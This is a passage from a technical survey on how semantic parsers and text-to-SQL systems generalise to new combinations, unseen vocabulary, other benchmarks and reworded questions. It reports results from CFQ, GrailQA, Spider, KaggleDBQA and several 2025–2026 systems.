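and the divergence is 1 − C_α. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common.

The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. A compound that makes up 10% of both training and test adds 0.1 to the overlap. If it makes up only 1% of training, it still adds about 0.08 with α at 0.1, but would add only about 0.03 with α at 0.5. The compound score therefore depends mainly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, while the atom score also reflects how often each part occurs.

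An algorithm builds each split by assigning questions to training or test one at a time. It raises compound divergence as far as it can while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The three splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7. Splitting CFQ by query template gives only 0.008, because CFQ has so many templates that a new one consists almost entirely of familiar combinations.

Keysers and colleagues trained three neural networks from scratch on about 96,000 questions. All three scored 97% to 99% on a random split but only 15% to 19% on the maximum-divergence splits. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. The most common error was leaving out part of the question. For example, when asked which female Spanish film producer was someone's spouse, the best system ignored "female".

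CFQ's questions are artificial, but results were similar on questions written by people. Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, applied a query split to four of the older SQL datasets: ATIS, GeoQuery, Scholar and Advising. A standard neural parser averaged 74.9% on a random split and 10.8% on new templates. In 75.7% of its errors on new templates, it produced a template from the training set.

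Their best modified parser reached 25.4% on new templates. It used ELMo, a pretrained model similar to BERT. It also tracked which question words it had already used, and was trained on automatic alignments between the words of questions and queries.

Oren and colleagues also tested DROP, a set of questions about text passages. The programs they used for it contain only operations, such as subtracting a minimum from a maximum, and no names. Accuracy fell from 45.4% to 1.6%, and the best variant reached 13.2%. To see whether the missing names made the task harder, they also removed the table and column names from the SQL queries before dividing them. Average accuracy on the development data fell from 14.5% to 9.8%. Under an ordinary query split, a test query can have the same outline as a training query and differ only in its tables and columns. The lower score suggests that a new outline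 is harder than a familiar one with different names.

*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* adapted the maximum-divergence method to human-written datasets by defining atoms and compounds from the queries alone. The table shows T5-Base's results on GeoQuery, with place names replaced by placeholders.

| Split of GeoQuery | Compound divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 92.9 |
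| By query template | 0.07 | 87.0 |
| Maximum divergence | 0.19 | 54.3 |
| Short queries in training, long ones in the test | 0.17 | 39.1 |

A pretrained model could thus handle most new templates and still fail on nearly half the questions when the combinations differed more. Rare vocabulary contributed to these failures. In 53% of the model's errors on the maximum-divergence split, the gold query contained an element that occurred in only one training example. Even if a split ensures that every element occurs in training, one occurrence may be too few to learn from.

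The same experiments included a parser that induces grammar rules from its training data. Combined with T5, it scored 100% on the tests of SCAN, an artificial dataset that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. On the maximum-divergence splits, the combination scored only 2.3 points higher than T5-Base alone on GeoQuery, and the parser's rules covered fewer than 1% of the questions on Spider. Success on an artificial dataset like SCAN is therefore weak evidence that a parser can handle new combinations in SQL.

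### What language models changed for new combinations

*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarises a 2022 study in which fine-tuning larger pretrained models generally left accuracy on new combinations unchanged or lowered it. Prompting with worked examples became more accurate as models grew, but smaller fine-tuned models were still more accurate.

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, set a new record on CFQ with a more elaborate form of prompting that needed only 1% of the usual training data. Their method has the model break the question into its grammatical parts, uses those parts to choose relevant worked examples, and then has the model build the query step by step.

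By 2026, ordinary fine-tuning was enough to do well on CFQ. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on several benchmarks that test new combinations. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each complete output for containing the right parts in the right structure. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

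| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, average of three maximum-divergence splits | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 21.8 |

On CFQ, nearly all the progress since 2019 comes from starting with a pretrained language model, and reinforcement learning adds only two or three points. Outputs longer than those in training remain difficult even on SCAN, which has a tiny vocabulary. Both models tested are small and date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

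*CompoST* (2025) found a similar weakness with DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia. The fine-tuning data contained every entity, property and elementary phrase in the test questions, but the models still did poorly at combining them.

### Both kinds of novelty in GrailQA

Gu and colleagues built the GrailQA benchmark to test parsers on both new names and new combinations. A program generated logical forms with up to four relations from Freebase. Graduate students rejected those that no user would plausibly ask about and wrote a question for each of the rest. Then 6,685 crowd workers reworded the questions. Filling in different entities brought the total to 64,331 questions.

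The test questions fall into three groups, depending on whether their schema items and logical forms appear in the training set. Entities such as people and places do not count as schema items.

| Group | Share of test questions | Schema items | Logical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 25% | all in training | in training |
| New combination | 25% | all in training | not in training |
| Unseen items | 50% | at least one not in training | not in training |

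For example, the training set might contain questions about the producers of plays, the theatres that staged them and the capacity of theatres. A question asking which theatres with at least 10,000 seats staged a play by a certain producer would be a new combination. A question about who created a television programme would belong to the third group if the training set had no questions about television. Gu and colleagues created this group by keeping five domains out of training for the validation set and ten others for the test set.

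The experiments covered two kinds of model. The generating model writes the logical form one symbol at a time. The ranking model lists the logical forms within two links of an entity named in the question and picks the best. Each was tested with BERT and with GloVe, an older set of word representations that ignores context. The table gives F1, which here compares the returned answers with the correct ones and allows partial credit.

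| Model, test set | Familiar | New combination | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating, GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Generating, BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Ranking, GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| Ranking, BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |

Replacing GloVe with BERT made almost no difference on familiar questions but added 22 to 26 points on questions with unseen items. For a question about which home games the Oakland Raiders had played, the generating model with GloVe chose the relation for a team's stadium, which had appeared in training. With BERT, it correctly chose the relation for a game's home team, although the training data didn't cover American football. The ranking model also benefited from considering only relations that Freebase records for the entity in question.

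Researchers still use GrailQA's three groups, for instance in *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026). Most recent papers report scores on the validation set. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the best of these scores in *GAPD*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to query Freebase in several steps. At each step the model chooses an action, such as searching for a relation, and Freebase returns the candidates, so the model can read the names of relations that were not in its training data.

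| System, validation set | Familiar | New combination | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA (2022), fine-tuned | 91.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| KnowCoder-A1 (2025), fine-tuned | 81.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 |
| KBQA-R1 (2025), fine-tuned | 91.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| GAPD (2026), fine-tuned | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), prompted | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet (2026), prompted | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |

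All these figures are from Sun and colleagues. The two prompted models used the step-by-step interface from *KBQA-R1* (2025) and answered a random sample of only 200 questions, including about 50 in each of the smaller groups.

SG-KBQA, submitted in September 2024, leads the hidden test set rankings on DKI Lab's *GrailQA* page. It has an F1 of 85.1 on new combinations and 80.8 on unseen items. Its overall score of 84.4 implies about 91 on familiar questions.

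### Which kind of novelty costs more

Unseen vocabulary is a far greater problem than new combinations for a parser that cannot interpret names outside its training data. The ordinary parser on Overnight and the generating model with GloVe on GrailQA failed almost completely on unseen vocabulary. Performance drops much less for systems that can interpret the names, and whether unseen vocabulary or new combinations hurt them more depends on the data.

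Whether unseen items or new combinations are harder in GrailQA differs between its validation and test sets. TIARA scored higher on unseen items than on new combinations in validation (80.7 against 74.8) but lower in the test (73.9 against 76.5). Two other systems with scores on both sets, RnG-KBQA and DecAF, also lost five or more points on unseen items between validation and test while gaining about two on new combinations. The likely reason is the choice of domains, since five or ten are too few to average out differences in difficulty. GAPD's validation score of 88.7 on unseen items might therefore be lower on the test set.

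The groups also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to training. Sun and colleagues did not fine-tune Claude 4.6 Sonnet on GrailQA, so all three groups should be about equally new to it. It still scored 13 points higher on questions with unseen items than on either of the other groups, probably because those questions are easier. More than two thirds of GrailQA's questions use a single relation, which leaves little to combine, so the more complex questions are likely to be concentrated in the new-combination group.

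Comparing GAPD with Claude on each group partly accounts for this. GAPD leads by 25 points on familiar questions, 18 on new combinations and 7 on unseen items. So fine-tuning on GrailQA seems to help least with unseen items, even though GAPD scores lower on new combinations. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample is small, but GAPD's lead over three older prompted systems is also smallest on unseen items.

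On Spider, new combinations seem to lower accuracy more than new vocabulary does. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* reports that T5-Base scored 82.0% under the question split. Under a query split with familiar databases, it scored 61.6% on test questions whose query elements all occurred in training and 53.9% on questions with at least one unseen element. New templates thus lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and unseen elements lowered it by about 8 more. The input included the schema, so the model had access to the names of tables and columns that no training query had used.

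Current text-to-SQL systems also receive the schema, and their language models can handle far more words than T5-Base could. Unseen names should therefore cause few errors, unless they are codes like those in CSS.

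## Training on one benchmark and testing on another

A database split within one benchmark is a mild test, because the same annotators wrote the training and test questions under the same rules. Suhr, Chang and colleagues point out in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing* (2020) that Spider's rules even excluded questions that need common sense, including those with phrases whose meaning depends on the domain.

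Accuracy often falls sharply when a parser is tested on a different benchmark from the one it was trained on. Only part of this drop is a failure to generalise, because the benchmarks also differ in the wording of the questions, the size of the databases, the complexity of the queries and the conventions used to write the gold queries.

### A Spider parser on eight older datasets

Suhr and colleagues trained one parser on both Spider and WikiSQL, then tested it on the eight older single-database datasets that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had divided by question and by query. Different researchers built these datasets between 1990 and 2018, for different purposes. The parser read the question and schema with a version of BERT, then generated the query one token at a time, copying values such as names from the question. It had no access to the databases' contents. On Spider's development set,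 it was competitive with the best systems of early 2020.

The table gives execution accuracy in percent. The last column gives the estimated share of questions that name every database column in which the gold query searches for a value. For example, "owners whose town is Leeds" names the town column, but "owners in Leeds" does not.

| Dataset | Questions after filtering (before) | Accuracy, filtered | Accuracy, all questions | Always returning nothing, all questions | Questions naming their columns |
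|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, development | 1,034, no filter | | 69.0 | 4.7 | 72.4 |
| GeoQuery | 532 (598) | 41.6 | 40.0 | 4.0 | 32.4 |
| IMDB | 107 (131) | 24.6 | 33.3 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Yelp | 54 (128) | 19.8 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 7.0 |
| Academic | 180 (196) | 8.2 | 12.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Restaurants | 27 (378) | 3.7 | 45.2 | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| Advising | 309 (2,858) | 2.3 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 0.5 |
| ATIS | 289 (486) | 0.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 0.2 |
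| Scholar | 394 (599) | 0.5 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 |

The filter is necessary because many gold queries in these datasets return nothing, and under execution accuracy, any wrong query that also returns nothing then counts as correct. On the full Advising set, a program that always returned an empty result would score 38.3%, against the parser's 35.2%. It would also beat the parser on Restaurants and Scholar and tie with it on ATIS. Suhr and colleagues therefore removed questions whose gold queries return nothing, along with those whose gold queries contain a value that the question does not supply. In Restaurants, for instance, "good" always means a rating above 2.5, which nobody could know without seeing examples. Some of the filtered datasets are very small, and one correct answer on Restaurants is worth 3.7 points.

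Some of the gap comes from how often the questions name the columns they need. Among the older datasets, GeoQuery has the largest share of such questions, and the parser was most accurate on it. But wording can't explain the whole gap, because the parser did three times as well on IMDB as on Academic, although fewer of IMDB's questions name their columns.

Query size also matters. Spider's gold queries use about 1.7 tables on average, compared with averages of 1.4 to 6.4 across the older datasets. The queries in ATIS, which has 32 tables, are a particular problem for this parser. To make prediction easier, the parser left out the join conditions, and a program added them afterwards by following the foreign keys. This shortened form can express only 17.3% of the gold queries in ATIS, mostly because a flight links to the airport data twice, once for departure and once for arrival. However,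 the parser did no better on ATIS when it wrote full SQL.

Testing on other benchmarks also changed which training choices looked worthwhile. Adding WikiSQL to the training data raised accuracy on Spider only from 68.4% to 69.0%, but raised accuracy on GeoQuery from 35.6% to 41.6%.

### Failures to generalise and dataset conventions

Suhr and colleagues examined 20 predictions from each of the eight filtered datasets. The shares below are of all 160 predictions, and one prediction can contain several errors.

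| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value looked up in the wrong column | 40.0% | searching directors' names for "James Bond", which is a film title |
| Condition left out | 31.3% | returning the year of every publication when the question names one paper |
| Value misread | 28.8% | treating "FIN 340" as a course name, when the table has a department and a number |
| Ambiguous output column | 26.9% | returning papers' titles when the gold query returns their identifiers |
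| Wrong output column | 20.0% | counting rows to find how many people live in Austin, when the table has a population column |

A parser is clearly wrong when it leaves out a condition stated in the question, or counts rows when the schema has a population column. A person who had never seen the database would get both right. They would also know to split "FIN 340" into department and number, since the schema has a separate column for each.

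The James Bond error is less clear-cut, because a parser could avoid it either with world knowledge or with a trial query that finds the name among the film titles. This parser had no access to the database's contents, so part of the largest category comes from a restriction that current agentic systems do not have. Looking up values would not settle every case, however. Mississippi is both a state and a river in GeoQuery, and only the phrase "next to the mississippi" shows that the question means the river.

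No system could reliably avoid errors when a question left the output columns ambiguous. "Papers from 2014" does not specify whether to return titles or identifiers, and the table has both. Scholar's annotators always chose the identifier, which is a convention of that dataset. A scorer that ignores extra columns, like the one for Spider 2.0, would accept an answer with both but still reject one with only titles.

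Conventions do not explain most of the fall, though. The parser averages about 13% on the eight filtered datasets. Even if the ambiguous column were the only mistake in every prediction that had one, and the scorer accepted all those predictions, the average would rise only to about 40%, compared with 69.0% on Spider. The rest of the fall comes from harder questions and real failures to generalise. This experiment cannot separate the two because the parser was never trained on the older datasets.

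### KaggleDBQA

*KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021) introduced a test built from eight databases that members of Kaggle, a data science competition site, had uploaded for their own use. Many column names are abbreviations, such as `t_fed_rev` for total federal revenue. Twenty annotators, who did not need to know SQL, wrote 400 questions. They saw column descriptions instead of names, so they could not copy the names into their questions. SQL experts then wrote the gold queries. Removing questions that the parsers of the time could not handle, such as yes-or-no questions, left 272.

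RAT-SQL, trained on Spider, scored 65.6% in exact set match on Spider's test set and 13.6% on KaggleDBQA. EditSQL, another parser, fell from 53.4% to 11.7%. KaggleDBQA's queries are more complex than Spider's, so a failure to generalise explains only part of these drops.

Lee and colleagues then measured how much different kinds of preparation help. They set aside about 30% of each database's questions (6 to 16 questions) for fine-tuning and tested on the rest. They also tried training the parser on the other seven KaggleDBQA databases and adding column descriptions from each database's documentation to the schema.

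| Training in addition to Spider | Without column descriptions | With column descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Questions on the other seven databases | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| A few questions on the target database | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Both | 22.8 | 26.8 |

The second row is close to a database split within KaggleDBQA. Without descriptions, training on questions the same annotators wrote about other databases added about three points. Training on a few questions about the target database added slightly more, and doing both added nine. The descriptions helped only after the parser had been trained on other databases with real documentation. For Spider, Lee and colleagues could supply only artificial descriptions that repeated the column names.

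Some questions depend on the documentation. For "How many samples come from other countries?" the gold query selects rows in which the column `origin` has the value 2, and only in the documentation is 2 defined as imported. An analyst at the organisation could look this up, so a fair test should include the documentation. Even with everything combined, the parser got almost three quarters of the questions wrong. Replacing the abbreviated column names with full ones raised accuracy only to 27.8%.

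### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Parsers like RAT-SQL learned nearly all their SQL from Spider. Developers now start from language models that can already write SQL, so cross-benchmark results are easier to interpret because the model can be tested before and after fine-tuning. If it scores badly on a new benchmark both times, the benchmark is probably hard. If fine-tuning improves scores only on the training benchmark, the model has mostly learned that benchmark's conventions.

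*OmniSQL* (2025) describes a family of models that allows this comparison. Its developers used language models to generate 2.5 million questions with databases, queries and step-by-step solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model for programming, on this synthetic data and the training sets of Spider and BIRD, which made up less than 1% of the total. They used no training data from the other three benchmarks in the table below. ScienceBenchmark covers research policy, astrophysics and cancer research, and EHRSQL covers health records. The last row covers the 135 tasks in Spider 2.0 that use SQLite, a common database program. *SemanticAgent* (2026) lists all these scores.

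| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | OmniSQL 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | OmniSQL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, test | 82.2 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| BIRD, development | 50.9 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| ScienceBenchmark | 45.2 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| EHRSQL | 24.3 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 42.4 |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite part | 1.5 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 11.9 |

OmniSQL 7B scored 87.9% on Spider and 10.4% on Spider 2.0. The model it was fine-tuned from fell just as steeply, from 82.2% to 1.5%, so most of the drop reflects how hard Spider 2.0 is rather than a failure on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning improved the smaller model on all five benchmarks, but it improved the larger one only on the three for which it had no training data. With training data this varied, there is no sign that the models learned only patterns specific to Spider and BIRD.

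Training on one benchmark can also improve results on another, though by less. *DualSQL* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on BIRD's training set alone. The eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60.9% to 71.1% on BIRD's development set and from 78.9% to 83.1% on Spider. The gain on BIRD is more than twice as large in points, but the model had fewer errors to correct on Spider. Training removed 26% of its errors on BIRD and 20% on Spider, a modest difference. If that difference comes from learning BIRD's conventions, they explain only a small part of the gain on BIRD.

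A text-to-SQL system that does well on Spider can still do poorly on harder databases. *MARS-SQL* (2025) reports that its system of three cooperating models, trained only on BIRD, scored 77.8% on BIRD's development set and 89.8% on Spider's test set. In a later comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESSSQL*, the same system solved 17 tasks (12.6%) in the SQLite part of Spider 2.0. OmniSQL 7B, which it had led by 14 points on BIRD, solved 18 (13.3%).

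The choice of training data seems to matter more than its quantity. In *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025), a model trained only on BIRD to select worked examples for a prompt did well on BIRD but much worse on Spider. Adding Spider's training data to BIRD's lowered performance on Spider even further, whereas adding more varied synthetic data helped. Correct labels also help. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that training on a corrected version of BIRD also improved results on two parts of Spider 2.0 that were not in the training data.

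### The same questions with and without examples from the database

An experiment can measure more cleanly how much familiarity with a database helps by keeping the test questions fixed and changing only whether the system has seen examples from their database. The difficulty of the questions, the scoring and the labels then stay the same.

Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, tested Codex, a then-current OpenAI model for programming, on Spider's 1,034 development questions. They put up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, either from the test question's own database or from one training database. Examples from the test database never shared a query template with the test question, so Codex could not answer just by putting new values into an example's query.

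| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same database | 75.7 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 82.5 |
| From another database | 75.7 | 74.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Giving Codex sixteen examples from the test database removed more than a quarter of its errors, while sixteen from another database made almost no difference. The examples from the test database showed Codex, among other things, how the tables join. Adding foreign keys to a prompt that listed only tables and columns raised accuracy by 1.3 points when there were no examples, but did not raise it when there were sixteen. Showing sample values from the tables still raised accuracy by over a point with sixteen examples, because the examples could not cover all the values.

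In a second study, Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *Selective Demonstrations for Cross-domain Text-to-SQL*, went up to 30 examples and added KaggleDBQA.

| Worked examples for Codex | Spider, development | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 26.8 |
| 20 from Spider's training databases, chosen at random | 78.7 | 38.0 |
| 20 from Spider's training databases, chosen for similar SQL | 82.1 | 53.3 |
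| 5 synthetic ones on the test database | 81.5 | 45.2 |
| 30 real ones on the test database, chosen at random | 84.6 | 71.7 |

On KaggleDBQA, giving the model 30 real examples from the database raised accuracy by 45 points without any change to the model itself. Most of its apparent inability to handle these databases was therefore due to missing information or guidance. However, 30 examples is a lot for a benchmark that averages 34 questions per database.

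Well-chosen examples from Spider alone raised Codex's score from 26.8% to 53.3%, more than half of the way to its score with the 30 real examples. To choose them, the system first wrote a draft query without examples, then looked for training questions whose draft queries were similar. These examples contain nothing about the Kaggle databases, so they must help by showing more generally how to write a certain kind of query and in what form. Codex still scores about 18 points higher with the 30 real examples than with the best set from other databases, partly because it gets more examples.

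To find out what Codex learned from the real examples, Chang and Fosler-Lussier replaced the questions and the SQL queries separately. When they kept the gold queries and had Codex write new questions for them, accuracy still rose greatly on both benchmarks. When they kept the real questions and replaced the gold queries with Codex's own attempts, accuracy rose a little on Spider and not at all on KaggleDBQA. The useful part is the SQL, which shows which columns people ask for, how the tables join, what format the values take and which conventions the annotators followed. For example, a few queries that return `paperid` would be enough to teach a model what Scholar's annotators expected.

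### HARE: earlier queries as examples

A business that has used its database for years already has such examples, because its analysts have saved their queries. *MEM-SQL* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, November 2026) introduces HARE, a benchmark that tests how well current models can use these saved queries. It contains 823 verified queries from Spider, BIRD, Spider 2.0 and BEAVER, a benchmark of company databases. From these, a language model generated 1,600 new requests, each reusing part of one or more earlier queries on the same database. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked and repaired them. Every gold query had to return at least one actual value, so a system can't score by returning nothing.

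The table gives execution accuracy for the six models tested. "No history" means the system finds the relevant part of the schema and uses it to write the query. DAIL-SQL takes its worked examples from the earlier queries. MEM-SQL is the new method.

| Model | No history | DAIL-SQL | MEM-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini4-Argon | 45.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| GLM5.3-Flash | 40.2 | 48.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2 | 45.5 | 51.0 |
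| GPT6-Luna | 36.1 | 42.9 | 49.9 |
| Granite4.2-8B | 35.2 | 39.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Average | 37.1 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

Models from 2026 therefore still benefit from knowledge of the particular database, and more than half of the gain comes from just showing them similar earlier queries.

MEM-SQL stores each earlier query in three forms. From the receptionist's query about dogs in Leeds, it would keep the whole query as a template with blanks, the join of `owner`, `pet` and `visit` as a reusable block, and the fact that "spent" refers to `visit.fee`. For a new question, a language model lists what the question requires of each of these three stores. If s(a, m) is the similarity between a requirement a and a stored item m, MEM-SQL uses a store only when

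minₐ maxₘ s(a, m) > τ,

where τ is a threshold set for that store. Even the requirement with the worst match must have a good enough item, so one excellent match cannot hide a gap elsewhere. MEM-SQL looks at the schema only if no store passes this test or the model judges the stored material insufficient. It answered 95.4% of the requests without the schema, which cut the input text by 76.6%.

Consulting the schema only on demand may be what raises accuracy, rather than the elaborate memory. Wang and colleagues also tested A-MEM, a general memory system for AI agents. It averaged 46.4% when it always consulted the schema and 50.0%, the same as MEM-SQL, when it did so only on demand. Leaving out the schema seems to help because it removes many irrelevant tables and columns from the model's input.

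How much history helps depends on how closely the new request resembles an old one.

| What the request keeps from an earlier query | MEM-SQL's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole query, with the question reworded | 88.2 |
| The whole query except its values | 77.7 |
| The meaning of certain columns and relations | 68.2 |
| One intermediate computation, with new values | 39.7 |
| The path that joins the tables | 31.3 |
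| One intermediate computation, within a new structure | 14.8 |

In the first two rows, the system has effectively seen the query template before, as under a question split. Chang and Fosler-Lussier excluded such cases, so HARE's gain of 12.9 points is not comparable with theirs. HARE's requests are also deliberately derived from the old queries, so it is unclear how often real users repeat themselves this closely.

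Average accuracy was 56.7% on requests that draw on one earlier query but 29.7% on those that draw on more than one. This is partly because the harder categories more often need several queries, but accuracy also drops within a category. For requests that place an intermediate computation in a new structure, it fell from 21.0% to 9.5%. Finding the earlier queries was not the obstacle in that category, since MEM-SQL retrieved all of them for 90.8% of the multi-query requests but answered only about one in ten correctly.

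The remaining errors fit the distinction between knowing a particular database and being skilled in SQL generally. MEM-SQL chose wrong tables less often than A-MEM, and these mistakes made up 21.4% of its errors, compared with 31.4% of A-MEM's. Errors in sums, counts and grouping were the largest category for both systems, at more than a third of each system's errors.

### Training on synthetic questions about the test databases

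If a database has no saved queries, a developer can have a language model invent some. Yang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with HarnessSQL, which trains small models to work as agents. The agent has four tools, which let it list the tables, inspect a schema, run a query and submit an answer. To create a training task, a program generates a query that runs on the database, then derives a question from it. A stronger model solves the task with the same tools. The small model first trains on the stronger model's successful attempts, then trains further by reinforcement learning.

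The training tasks cover 79 databases. Thirty of these come from the SQLite part of Spider 2.0, which is also the main test. Training therefore includes the test databases but not the test questions. The other two tests in the table, LiveSQLBench and BIRD-Interact, use databases that were not in training. In BIRD-Interact, the agent must also question a simulated user. The scores are for Qwen3-8B.

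| Stage | Spider 2.0, SQLite part (databases in training) | LiveSQLBench | BIRD-Interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, no training | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Tools only | 15.5 | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| Tools and learning from solved tasks | 30.4 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement learning as well | 45.2 | 24.8 | 9.0 |

The larger Qwen3-14B rose from 22.2% with tools alone to 54.8% on Spider 2.0 after both stages of training.

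Training doubled the agent's accuracy on LiveSQLBench, so much of what it learned clearly transfers. But accuracy on the training databases nearly tripled. The first stage, learning from solved tasks, almost doubled the score on those databases and raised it by only about a third on LiveSQLBench. The second stage, reinforcement learning, multiplied both scores by about 1.5. The first stage may therefore have taught the model facts about the 30 training databases, and the second mainly how to work with the tools. Settling this would require training a model the same way on other databases and testing it on these 30.

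Whether the 45.2% is a fair result depends on what it is claimed to show. A company that installs such an agent can give the developer access to its database first, and nobody has to write a gold query by hand. For such a company, the score is a reasonable estimate of what preparation achieves, provided that no synthetic question nearly repeats a test question. *SemanticAgent*, which also generated training questions from the test databases, removed 764 synthetic examples that overlapped too much with test examples.

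The same score does not show how well the agent would handle a database it has never seen, and Yang and colleagues accordingly label the test in-domain. It is also not a fair basis for ranking HarnessSQL above OmniSQL or MARS-SQL, which were not trained on these databases and had no access to the four tools. HarnessSQL's 24.8% on LiveSQLBench is the better guide to performance on a database that the developer cannot see in advance. OmniSQL 7B and MARS-SQL scored 7.0% and 7.4% there, but Qwen3-8B reached 12.2% with the tools alone, so part of HarnessSQL's lead comes from being able to explore the database before answering.

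## Changing only the schema or only the wording

Researchers can find out what causes a drop in accuracy by changing one thing in a benchmark, such as a column's name or a question's wording, while keeping the data and the question's meaning the same. If a system then gets a question wrong that it used to get right, the change is the likely cause. A database split cannot isolate causes this way, because every test database brings new names, table structures and questions at once.

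The clinic's database can illustrate the main kinds of change:

| What changes | Question | Correct query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "List the name of each owner whose town is Leeds." | `SELECT name FROM owner WHERE town = 'Leeds'` |
| Synonyms in the question | "List the name of each client whose city is Leeds." | the same |
| Column name removed from the question | "List the name of each owner from Leeds." | the same |
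| Column renamed in the database | the original question | `SELECT name FROM owner WHERE city = 'Leeds'` |
| Towns moved to a new table | the original question | `SELECT owner.name FROM owner JOIN address ON address.owner_id = owner.owner_id WHERE address.town = 'Leeds'` |

A person who can read the schema would find the right column in all five rows, but a system that just looks for the question's words among the column names would find it only in the first and last.

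If B is the share of questions that a system gets right before the change and wrong after it, and R the share that go the other way, then

drop in accuracy = B − R.

Accuracy can drop only slightly, or not at all, even when many answers change between right and wrong. In *Dr.Spider*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reversed the sort order that 192 questions asked for, for example from "oldest to youngest" to "youngest to oldest". Codex scored 57.8% both before and after. But it got only 87.4% of the questions it had first answered correctly right again, so it lost about 14 questions and gained about as many others.

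### Rewording Spider's questions

Spider suits this kind of test because its questions often repeat the database's column names. Three early tests reworded these questions, and the table shows how each affected RAT-SQL with BERT.

| Test | What changes | Questions | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Syn (2021) | synonyms replace the words for tables and columns | 1,034, of which 873 reworded | 69.7 | 48.2 | exact set match |
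| Spider-Realistic (2020) | column names removed, except those the question asks to see | 508 | 72.3 | 62.1 | execution accuracy |
| Spider-DK (2021) | questions need knowledge of the domain | 535, of which 265 altered | 73.3 | 40.9 | exact set match |

Four graduate students chose the synonyms in Spider-Syn by hand, using common words that suited the domain (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*). For example, "flight code" could replace "flight number", although "code" and "number" are not synonyms elsewhere. With these substitutions, the parser chose the wrong columns more often but still mostly chose the right operations. Its F1 on `SELECT` fell from 91.0 to 69.9, while its F1 on SQL keywords fell only from 89.7 to 87.6.

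Gan and colleagues then gave the parser the synonyms as alternative names for the tables and columns, without retraining it. Its score on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6%, which recovered two thirds of the loss. The 62.6% is a best case, because the list contained exactly the synonyms used in the test. With an automatically generated list, the parser scored 56.0%.

*Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) went further with Spider-Realistic, rewriting questions so that often no word stands for the column. "How many pets have a greater weight than 10?" becomes "How many pets are over 10 lbs?" Accuracy fell on the rewritten questions, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the Spider score covers all 1,034 development questions, while the Spider-Realistic score covers only 508 with more complex queries. Comparing two versions of the parser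 on the same questions is safer, and it shows that stored values can make up for a missing column name. Access to the database's contents raised accuracy by 2.5 points on Spider, from 69.8% to 72.3%, but by almost 10 on Spider-Realistic, from 52.4% to 62.1%.

Spider-DK is not purely a test of wording, since some of its gold queries change too. Gan, Chen and Purver (2021), in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, added knowledge of five kinds:

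- One word can stand for two columns, as when "name" means a first name and a last name.
- The answer can require a simple inference. Sorting people from oldest to youngest means descending order by age but ascending order by date of birth.
- The database can write a value differently, such as "USA" for "American".
- A single word can imply a condition. "Abandoned dogs" are those with a 1 in the column `abandoned_y`.
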